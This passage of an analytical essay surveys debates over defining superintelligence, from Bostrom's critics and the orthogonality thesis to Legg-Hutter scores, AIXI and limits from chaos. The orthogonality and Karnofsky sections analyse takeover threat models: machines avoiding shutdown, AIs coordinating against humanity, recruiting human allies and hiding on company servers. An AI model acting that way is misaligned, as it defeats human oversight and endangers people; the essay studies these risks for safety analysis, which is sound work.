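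In an intelligence explosion, a system that meets the weak reading might soon produce one that meets the strong reading. But an argument that relies on this needs a further premise about how self-improvement works.

### Fodor's three senses of intelligence

In a 2018 critique of *Superintelligence*, James Fodor argues that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses. Sometimes it means the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do. Elsewhere it is a quantity on a single scale, similar to IQ. When Bostrom discusses goals, it is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end.

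Fodor thinks that no single sense of the term makes all of Bostrom's claims plausible. In the first sense, the machine is better than people at designing AI, but Bostrom's model of explosive growth treats intelligence as one number, *I*, that grows exponentially because its growth rate is proportional to its current level (d*I*/d*t* = *kI*). Fodor says that if intelligence is a collection of separate skills, there is no such number to put in the equation.

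One reader replied that a machine could improve several abilities at once, and a simple model supports this. Suppose skill at programming, *x*, improves at a rate proportional to skill at mathematics, *y*, and vice versa, so that d*x*/d*t* = *ky* and d*y*/d*t* = *kx*. If they start at the same level, both grow exponentially, even though neither is "intelligence". But if *y* can't improve, *x* grows only linearly. So explosive growth doesn't require a single scale, but it does require every essential ability to keep improving.

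Fodor answered that human intelligence and the history of AI both look like many separate adaptations to particular tasks, with few general principles behind them. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2018, but it is less convincing now that general-purpose language models have improved at programming, mathematics and writing at the same time.

He makes a similar complaint about what Bostrom calls cognitive superpowers, which include hacking, social manipulation and technological research. A machine that was only good at planning might have none of them. This isn't much of a problem for Bostrom. He can use the broad sense throughout, because a machine that can do everything people can do can also plan.

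The broad sense causes more trouble for Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence could have a goal as absurd as maximising the number of paperclips. Human cognitive abilities include pondering moral dilemmas and criticising one's own desires. Fodor finds it extraordinarily unlikely that a machine proficient at these would never doubt such a goal. Plenty of people with a deep knowledge of literature or moral philosophy have had terrible goals, but this is weak evidence against Fodor's view because their goals were human ones.

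### Whether a superintelligence could have any goal

Vincent Müller, who ran the expert surveys with Bostrom, developed this objection with Michael Cannon in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They reduce the argument to two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

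They accept both premises, but only with "intelligence" meaning something different in each. The claim about losing control requires general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. The orthogonality thesis uses instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon's main example is an improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Programs like it are already far better than people at Go and threaten nobody, because they consider only the board. To be dangerous, the machine would have to consider more than the board and realise that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of these thoughts could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go, and they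 find the line between the two sets of thoughts arbitrary.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström gives the best reply. He argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because robbing banks, avoiding shutdown and persuading people are all ways to achieve a goal. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since otherwise it would lack an ability that people have, but he denies that reflection would usually change them.

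Suppose a machine that wants only paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It has to compare the two goals by some standard, and its standard is the number of paperclips. By that measure, switching is nearly always worse. Häggström allows for odd exceptions, such as a more powerful machine that offers the first machine a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it switches and threatens to destroy every paperclip if it doesn't.

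He treats the Go machine the same way. It can consider the statement that killing everyone has negative utility, but if utility means games won, it will judge the statement false. A more intelligent machine would be better at rejecting false statements, so rejecting this one isn't a sign of stupidity.

His argument fails if three contested claims in moral philosophy are all true: that there is an objective morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and that any such agent who discovers it will act on it. Häggström doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out, so he concludes that this possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Even if all three are true, humans might not survive. If the objective morality is to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence might replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

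He answers the charge of equivocation well, because one sense of intelligence now covers both the machine's abilities and its goals. His assumption that the machine has a fixed final goal is weaker. He admits that this is somewhat circular, and he suspects that people may have no final goals. Machines trained on human writing might also lack fixed final goals, although that wouldn't guarantee that their goals changed for the better.

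The orthogonality thesis is also only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises the step from "a machine could have any goal" to "hostile goals are likely". There is little evidence about how likely they are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. This uncertainty is about whether a machine would turn on people, and it doesn't affect whether the machine could win if it did.

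### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) dispute the step from intelligence to power. They argue that power is what matters, and define it as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge and tools. In that sense, the two argue, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

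Narayanan and Kapoor replace the usual argument with two causal steps. Growing capabilities may give AI systems more power, and more power may lead to a loss of human control. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. By their account, people who worry about superintelligence have given up on preventing capable systems from becoming powerful, and hope instead to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on preventing systems from gaining power, for example by giving each system only the access its task requires.

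*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, doubling its skill at writing software would not give it a factory or a seat in government.

The obvious reply is that technology comes from intelligence, so a machine that was much better at research could invent tools that people don't have. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on this when they describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation. They suggest that a nation that alone possessed it might overwhelm others as the Conquistadors did the Aztecs. But they also think rivals could sabotage a project to build it fairly easily, so the advantage depends on the project surviving long enough to produce weapons.

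Narayanan and Kapoor also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI, and they predict that it won't meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The first claim is partly true by definition, because people with AI become more capable as the AI does. It offers little reassurance unless the AI on the human side actually helps, and it may not help if it has the same flaw as the system people are fighting.

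So their essay shows that step 3 needs a separate argument about access, time and physical resources, but not that a superintelligence would be harmless. Replacing "intelligence" with "capability" neither supplies that argument nor makes the threshold more precise.

### Many copies of a human-level AI

Some people who worry about catastrophe think they can make their case without superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat people by outnumbering them. He sets aside why AIs would want to coordinate against humanity and asks only what would happen if they did.

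His numbers come from estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Training the first human-level AI might take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, and running one copy about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so one copy uses about 3.15 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a year. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for a year (about 317 million on these figures), equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each machine.

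Karnofsky compares human-level AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation using only the internet. He doesn't think switching off the servers would be an easy solution, because the AIs could recruit human allies, rent property through them, or hide what they were doing on a company's own machines. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he described a world with enough hardware for tens or hundreds of billions of human-level machines, which would do most of the world's thinking.

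In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, describes fewer but much faster copies. He expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Even one million would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, although they might have to wait for laboratories, factories and other software to respond.

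This argument replaces the vague phrase "greatly exceeds" with a number of copies that people can estimate. But *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, points out that "human-level" is unclear too. It also questions how useful the copies would be. A manager suddenly given a million new staff would not know how to organise them, and new products need physical prototypes, trials and regulatory approval. Rival states would compete for the same technology and might attack it. The reply still treats an AI takeover as plausible, even without hundreds of millions of copies.

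An initial population of three hundred million would also not be decisive by itself. The United States has slightly more people and can't defeat everyone else combined. The argument depends on the number continuing to grow, or on the copies coordinating much better than people do. If they coordinated that well, the whole group might count as a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Karnofsky would then have shown how human-level systems could together become a superintelligence, without assuming that anyone builds one.

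### Disaster from narrow systems

Sotos goes further and argues that narrow systems, which he calls "savants", are enough for disaster. He separates the intelligence that makes decisions from the systems through which it acts, such as weapons, laboratories and words. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, which killed a million people in two years. Smallpox has no intelligence, yet Sotos says it brought down the Aztec civilisation.

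He concludes that a superintelligence would merely join the people who can already cause a catastrophe, and gives a formula for how much difference it would make. Suppose *N* independent people or machines can each end civilisation, each with a small probability *P* of doing so in any year. The median time until someone does is about 0.693/(*NP*) years. With 3,000 molecular biologists, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year, this is 231 years. Adding one more biologist, or a superintelligence with the same probability, shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years and the addition shortens it by less than seven hours.

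These results assume that a superintelligence adds no more risk than one more biologist. Sotos also considers a murderous superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which he equates with about 50,000 biologists. He says the world is likelier to face that many dangerous people than such a machine, and to face them sooner. But adding the machine to his original 3,000 biologists would cut civilisation's median lifetime from 231 years to about 13. The importance of superintelligence therefore depends on how many dangerous people there already are and how much more dangerous the machine is than any of them.

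Some of his points hold whatever the numbers are. If people are already 99% likely to destroy civilisation within twenty years, a superintelligence can raise that probability by at most one percentage point. Safeguards on weapons and laboratories would be worth having even if nobody built a superintelligence. His claim that the necessary savants must arrive first is less certain, because a general system could learn biology along with everything else.

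Sotos remarks that "intellect is not all", since snakes bite five million people a year and kill a hundred thousand of them. His argument shows that people could suffer a catastrophe without a superintelligence. But snakes kill people without taking control, so the example doesn't show that a narrow system could overpower humanity and stay in charge.

### "Overwhelming superintelligence"

In 2025 and 2026, AI safety writers discussed online whether a narrower term would help. The writer who started the discussion had noticed people using "superintelligence" for systems that were very good at some coding tasks but could not generalise or stay focused. He chose a clumsy name, "overwhelming superintelligence", for the more dangerous possibility because he did not want to defend a popular word against every new use. The term means an AI overwhelmingly more capable than humanity as a whole. Such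 an AI could outthink everyone strategically, and it would push any small mismatch between its goals and human ones to an extreme.

He didn't think a machine merely smarter than any individual was necessarily so threatening, and he believed people could build one without everyone dying. He still worried about running many such machines at once, because they might gradually gain power or build something stronger.

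Some participants saw no need for a new term. They said Bostrom's definition was already strict enough, and that people had only recently started using "superintelligence" to mean being better than most people at a few tasks. One was willing to add terms for finer distinctions but not to abandon an established term because of marketing.

A more serious objection was that "overwhelming" isn't a degree of intelligence. Whether an AI can overwhelm humanity also depends on how well the world defends itself, so a system might do it without being vastly smarter than people. Another participant said that the relevant opponent was the part of humanity's intelligence that people could coordinate, which may be far less than the total. This makes the strongest of the three readings stricter than the argument needs, because a machine less capable than all of humanity working together could still defeat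 people who fail to coordinate.

The original writer saw the definition's dependence on the state of the world as an advantage, because it means people can reduce the danger either by not building such a system or by making civilisation harder to overwhelm. But it also means that testing the machine alone could not show whether it qualified. Others suggested "takeover-capable AI", which names the danger directly, and "independence-gaining AI", for a system that could obtain energy and hardware without further human help. The participant who proposed the second term noted that a computer already in control of a factory would need less intelligence to qualify than one without such equipment.

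## Formal measures of intelligence that do not refer to humans

All the definitions so far compare machines with people, so they depend on which people and tasks are chosen and how large a lead is required. Some computer scientists have tried to avoid this by defining intelligence without mentioning people. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' definitions have in common, settled on an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this phrase into a formula, the Legg-Hutter score. Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind, and both men co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*.

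### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment is whatever responds to those actions. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. This goal can cover many different tasks, because an environment can give rewards for anything, such as winning at chess or solving a puzzle.

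In Legg and Hutter's example, an agent guesses how many heads two coins will show and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best plan is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, that plan wins only 18% of rounds, while an agent that keeps count and switches to guessing two heads then wins 81%. The game therefore tests whether the agent can learn.

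An agent's result in one environment, *V*, is its expected total reward there. Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which the total can never exceed 1, so *V* lies between 0 and 1. They include every such environment that a computer program could simulate, and they consider this class wide enough because they see no evidence that the physical world contains anything a program couldn't simulate.

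### Why simpler environments count for more

There are infinitely many of these environments, so they can't all have equal weight in an average. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and continues with 58, but graders of an intelligence test would mark that answer wrong.

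Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, measures how simple something is by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long random string has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will produce it. The programs run on a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Choosing a reference machine is similar to choosing a programming language.

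Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The score of an agent *a* is the sum, over all the environments *e*, of the weight multiplied by the agent's expected reward:

Score(*a*) = Σ<sub>*e*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*e*)</sup> × *V*(*a*, *e*)

By this measure Deep Blue has very little intelligence. It gets a high reward in chess, which has a small weight, and does badly in almost every other environment. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude program that only records which action brought the highest reward after each observation would score higher. So the formula distinguishes general ability from narrow skill without a separate rule about the number of domains.

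### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already defined the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with the weights in the formula as initial probabilities. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments in which that observation was likely and lowers the others. To choose an action, it considers every way the future could unfold and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because the expected total already includes any later reward that an experiment is likely to bring.

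AIXI has the highest average, but it doesn't do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine someone who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Saying yes wins the note, so by the thirteenth an intelligent player will say yes. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. Someone not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive by luck.

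Nobody can build AIXI or calculate a Legg-Hutter score exactly, because no program can compute *K* in general. To prove that a program is the shortest one that produces a given output, you have to rule out every shorter program. Some of these may run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will eventually stop, so you can keep finding shorter programs without knowing whether you have found the shortest. Even if *K* were computable, working through all possible futures would take far too long.

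Legg and Hutter don't think this disqualifies the definition. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no regularities of any kind, although nobody can check a sequence for all of them. If randomness meant passing a fixed set of tests, someone could construct an obviously patterned sequence that passed. A practical intelligence test could still estimate the score from a sample of environments.

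### A scale with a defined top

The Legg-Hutter score is useful in the debate about superintelligence because it has a defined maximum and treats the human level as just one point below it. "More intelligent than a human" then means "higher on the scale", and AIXI is an exact description of an agent above the human level.

Genewein and colleagues use the score this way when they place AGI, superintelligence and AIXI on one continuum. They argue that the exact thresholds matter little if the gap between AGI and superintelligence is large. But they don't use the score literally, and their working definition of superintelligence still compares it with groups of human experts.

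Researchers have listed several problems with the theory of AIXI. Programs that approximate AIXI improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. AIXI also can't regard itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments, and none of those can contain AIXI, which isn't computable. A 2025 extension of the theory addresses this problem. An average over all computable worlds may not be relevant to usefulness in the actual one. Restricting the score to tasks of human interest would bring back the choice that the formula was meant to avoid and would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI.

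AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its particular environment, whereas a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, so Genewein and colleagues say that a fair comparison would give AIXI the same text first. Even then, a more specialised system might do better on a particular set of tests, though AIXI would eventually overtake it as the set grew broader.

A bigger problem for setting a threshold is that nobody knows where people fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple environments but were unsure about more complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. They wondered whether some machine learning algorithms might score about as well as a person.

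### The ranking depends on the reference machine

The choice of reference machine determines the formula's weights, so whoever chooses it indirectly decides whether mathematics matters more than negotiation. For example, mazes are simpler, and so get more weight, in a programming language with a built-in command for drawing them than in one with a built-in command for running auctions.

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and an auction. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the auction, while agent B's is 0.4 in the maze and 0.9 in the auction.

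| Reference machine | Weight of maze | Weight of auction | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze is simpler | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.425 |
| Auction is simpler | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.325 | 0.55 |

A is more intelligent on one machine and B is more intelligent on the other, although neither agent has changed.

The choice of reference machine can change an environment's weight by a large factor, although the usual reply is that the choice hardly matters. Any reference machine can imitate any other with a fixed extra program. If that program is 100 bits long, switching machines changes an environment's complexity by at most about 100 bits. That is trivial for an environment with a complexity of a billion bits, but each bit changes the weight by a factor of two, so 100 bits can change it by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change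 the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. They use a version of the score that discounts later rewards and also lies between 0 and 1. Their theorems concern *universal weightings*, which give every computable environment some positive weight, as the choice of any reference machine does. They proved the following for every positive number ε, however small:

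- Whichever universal weighting defines the score, there is another one such that an AIXI based on it scores less than ε above the lowest possible score.
- For any AIXI, there is a universal weighting under which it scores at most ε, while the highest possible score is at least 1 − ε.
- For any policy that a program could follow, there is a universal weighting under which it scores within ε of the maximum. This includes the policy of doing nothing.

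They also proved that if rewards stop counting after a fixed number of steps, there is a universal weighting under which all policies are equally good.

The main proof uses an environment that punishes the agent for breaking a chosen rule, which can be any rule, such as always pressing the left key. This environment behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of environments while the agent follows the rule, but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. Suppose AIXI initially considers the punishing environment ten times as likely as the ordinary mixture. Breaking the rule then has only a 1/11 chance of going unpunished, so AIXI expects a reward of at most 1/11, or about 0.09, from breaking it. If AIXI expects more than 0.1 from following the rule, it will follow it. It never learns that it could have broken the rule without punishment, because the two possibilities look identical as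 long as it obeys.

Prediction doesn't have this problem. A program that predicts the next digit of a sequence receives the right answer whatever it predicted, and if a program could generate the sequence, changing the reference machine adds only a limited number of errors. But an agent observes only the consequences of the actions it takes. One remedy is to make the agent explore more, but Leike and Hutter point out that the known method requires experiments that the agent itself expects to cause large losses or be very dangerous.

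The theorems prove that bad weightings exist, but reasonable ones might still largely agree. Leike and Hutter consider the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to identify the simplest machines by how easily they can imitate each other, but proved that his method gives no answer. One could instead accept only machines that can imitate some standard machine with a short program, but someone would still have to choose the standard, and a bad machine might pass. For example, with ε at 0.001, the machine that produces the punishing environment needs at most 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one.

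### Nothing dominates everywhere

If one system is better than another on every dimension, it ranks higher however the dimensions are weighted. This test can't rank policies over the set of all computable environments, where each environment is a dimension. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is *Pareto optimal* over this set, which means that no other policy does at least as well as it in every environment and better in at least one.

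If two agents behave differently, each does better than the other in some computable environment. One such environment leads both agents to the first point at which their choices differ, then gives full reward for ever if the agent makes the first one's choice and nothing if it doesn't. Another environment does the opposite. So even AIXI doesn't dominate an agent that always presses the same key, because some environment rewards only pressing that key.

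Bostrom's definition needs a restriction on domains such as "of interest", because without one no machine could be better than people at everything, nor could people be better than chimpanzees at everything. Excluding environments that reward arbitrary behaviour makes it possible to be better in all the rest, but requires a judgement about which environments matter.

### The no free lunch theorem

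A better-known result, the no free lunch theorem, seems to rule out general intelligence. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a version of it for search in 1997. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) explains that the theorem assumes every possible function is equally likely. Under that assumption, if a program is searching for the highest value of an unknown function, no method that avoids checking the same point twice does better on average than random search. A method that always moves towards higher values finds the peak no sooner, on average, than one that always moves towards lower values.

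Suppose, for example, that there are three boxes and at least one contains a prize, which leaves seven possible arrangements. If all seven are equally likely, finding a prize takes an average of 11/7 attempts, or about 1.57, regardless of the order in which someone opens the boxes. Finding one box empty gives no reason to prefer either of the remaining two.

Now suppose the first two boxes always match, so that either both contain prizes or neither does. Only three arrangements are left. Someone who knows this and finds the first box empty will skip the second and open the third. This strategy finds a prize in an average of 4/3 attempts, while opening the boxes in order takes 5/3. The clever searcher now has an advantage because the boxes follow a pattern.

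The theorem holds exactly when every rearrangement of a function's values is as likely as the original. For photographs, this would mean that a picture of a face is no more likely than the same pixels in a random order. Almost all functions have no pattern, so an average that weights every function equally mostly measures performance on noise.

Legg and Hutter reply that the no free lunch theorem doesn't apply to their score, because they don't weight all environments equally. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, also propose replacing equal weights with weights based on Kolmogorov complexity. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) adds that preferring simple answers is enough to learn from simple data.

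Simplicity, however, helps only a little with search. Everitt and colleagues proved that weighting simpler functions more heavily gives some methods an advantage. But under weak assumptions, no computable method finds the maximum much faster than random search, even with this weighting. For example, if one of a million boxes holds a prize, the arrangement is simple to describe because only the box's number is needed, but opening the wrong boxes gives no clue to the right one.

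A more direct reply is that the theorem applies to people as well as machines. If every possible task were equally likely, human experts would do no better than chance. But doctors do diagnose diseases and engineers do build bridges, so the tasks people face must have patterns. The theorem doesn't rule out a machine that exploits those patterns better than people do.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that the theorem makes any truly general definition of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's, unachievable. It adds that a system with finite energy would have almost none to spend on each of infinitely many tasks. But the Legg-Hutter score doesn't require equal effort on every task. The weights it gives to environments have a finite sum, so a finite list of environments carries all but a tiny fraction of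 the total weight.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that people aren't general. They say even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, objected that the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. They are probably right, but this makes superintelligence easier to achieve, since a machine has to beat people only at tasks of human interest. They propose AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do.

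A specialised program may beat a general one at its specialty. The general program could still be a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, which compares it with humans rather than with other machines.

### AGI relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim to have built AGI is undefined, rather than false, unless it specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget for computing, memory, data, time and tools. An agent counts as AGI relative to these choices if it meets nine conditions. One, breadth, requires the agent to have at least a given probability of reaching a given standard on a randomly drawn task. Others concern how well it adapts, transfers what it has learned to new tasks, and judges its own chances of success.

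Majumdar proves that an agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof uses an agent that is good at one task and bad at another, which counts as AGI if the distribution contains only the first task but not if it contains only the second.

He also describes AGI as fragile, because "arbitrarily small" changes in the tasks could make an agent lose that status. His proof doesn't support this, because it requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and the agent currently never fails, more than 5% of the tasks would have to be replaced with ones it can't do. An agent that already fails on 4% would lose the status if slightly more than 1% were replaced. So the status is less fragile the further an agent is above the threshold.

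Another theorem, which he uses to argue that universal robustness is impossible, has a similar flaw. It treats a disturbance that spoils any tasks as a violation of the standard, but a disturbance that spoils 1% of tasks doesn't violate a standard that tolerates 5%.

Majumdar's result about averages is more useful for superintelligence. For a finite list of tasks, an agent's lowest possible average across all distributions equals its result on its worst task, so an agent that does well on every task does well on average however often each one comes up. Majumdar's definition doesn't compare agents with people, but the same reasoning applies to such a comparison. The relativity he describes affects systems that do better than people on some tasks and worse on others, but a system that outperforms people on every listed task also outperforms them on average under any distribution.

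Majumdar's last major claim is that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent is AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, which holds that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether a trait such as intelligence is undecidable. Majumdar's own framework also poses a difficulty for the claim, because it considers only agents that stay within a budget. If the budget limits running time and the list of tasks is finite, an evaluator can run a deterministic agent on every task and check the results.

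Even if the theorem applied, it would rule out only a method that works for all agents. Programmers often prove that a particular program will finish, although no method can do this for every program. So Majumdar goes too far in concluding that a self-improving AI could not rely on certifying its own generality. An AI could still test whether its successor was better at a specified set of tasks.

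Majumdar calls AGI forecasts that don't specify the tasks "category errors". "Incomplete" would be a simpler description, since a forecaster can fix them by naming a test and the conditions for passing it.

### Whether something smarter is always possible

Under any fixed universal weighting, for every computable agent there is another with a higher intelligence score. This follows from Leike and Hutter's proof that computable agents can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score but cannot reach it. If a program could reproduce a person's behaviour, the same is true of people, so the human level isn't the top of the scale.

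The proof doesn't show how to build the smarter agent. It uses a table that lists AIXI's action for every possible history up to some number of steps. Nobody can fill in such a table, because no program can compute AIXI's actions in general. The table would also be enormous. With two possible actions and ten possible responses at each step, there are about ten trillion possible histories of only ten steps. Legg and Hutter would count a machine that used such a table as intelligent, since their score ignores efficiency, but we can infer little from this about what anyone could build.

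The theory also does not determine how far above people a machine could score. If a program could reproduce a particular person's behaviour, then under some universal weighting that person scores within a millionth of the maximum, and even AIXI would score barely higher. "Greatly exceeds" therefore has no fixed meaning on this scale until someone chooses the reference machine and decides how large a difference is great.

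## Limits on any intelligence, and whether a different kind of thinking exists

AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, but the score doesn't measure what a machine near that maximum could do in the real world. Another approach to superintelligence is to ask what no machine could do, however intelligent. Genewein and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they list six kinds of limit.

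| Limit | What it rules out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | signals faster than light, and unlimited computing or storage in a finite space with finite energy | a message to Mars takes at least three minutes |
| Real time | speeding up an experiment that nobody can simulate accurately | a 30-year study of a drug takes 30 years |
| Manipulating matter | building things instantly, without energy, or in arrangements that physics doesn't allow | concrete needs time to set |
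| Ignorance | predicting or controlling what one can't observe precisely enough | the weather on a given day next month |
| Complexity | solving every case of certain problems quickly | the very shortest route through any list of cities (probably) |
| Logic | answering every well-posed question | whether any given program will eventually stop |

Some of these limits are so distant that they hardly constrain any intelligence. Bremermann's limit, a maximum speed for computation that follows from quantum physics and relativity, allows a one-kilogram computer to process about 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second. In his argument about copies, Karnofsky assumed that a human-level AI would need about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. Even if each operation involves a thousand bits, the limit allows a one-kilogram machine to run 10<sup>33</sup> times faster than that.

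Genewein and colleagues admit that their list is little help with concrete cases, such as whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a full human brain, or restore the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. No known law of physics rules out a cure for ageing, but that doesn't mean anyone could find one. The list is more helpful on how long things would take. If someone invented a treatment tomorrow, it would take decades to confirm directly that it added decades to people's lives, although signs of slower ageing might appear sooner. A mind running at ten thousand times human speed would do the research faster but would have to wait just as long for that direct evidence.

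### Chaos and the value of better measurement

A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. Suppose errors grow tenfold at every step, and a prediction becomes useless once the error reaches a metre. Someone who measures the starting position to the nearest millimetre has three steps before that happens. A superintelligence that measures a million times more precisely, to the nearest nanometre, has nine. The millionfold improvement adds only six steps, because six tenfold increases make a million. To gain six more steps, it would have to measure distances as small as a proton.

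If errors grow by a factor *g* per step, measuring *F* times more precisely extends a prediction by log(*F*)/log(*g*) steps. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use this to argue that some skills have a low ceiling for any intelligence. Writing for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, they assume a machine that has unlimited computing power and is constrained only by the laws of physics. Any ceiling on that machine also applies to a weaker one. In their standard example, the weather, detailed simulations of the atmosphere do worse after about ten days than a guess from historical averages.

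*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyzes a simpler case. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the next, and the player tries to keep it there as long as possible. Suppose the ball strikes a disk a tiny distance *x* from where the player expected. Because the disk's surface is curved, the ball leaves in a direction that is off by at least 2*x*/*R* radians, where *R* is the radius. By the time it reaches the next disk, a distance *L* away, it is off by at least 2*Lx*/*R*, which is 5*x* with these measurements.

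After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom grows by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the ball may miss the next one. Better equipment can't prevent this because, by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more precisely than an atom's width makes its velocity less certain. On the same figures, a person who can aim to a tenth of a millimetre can plan about three bounces. A superintelligence could plan more, but its advantage would come from finer machining and cameras, and would end after about a dozen bounces.

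Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Noughts and crosses has no headroom because people already play it perfectly, while chess has plenty. Pinball has little because no intelligence can play it well.

Yet some people are much better at real pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals avoid the chaotic parts of the board. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to the flipper. In the discussion under *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a reader similarly argued that a good superintelligent planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. According to *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, the limits are real but wouldn't stop a machine from outsmarting humanity.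 Chaos does rule out stories in which an AI makes a single remark to its operator and foresees the long chain of accidents leading from that remark to the end of the world.

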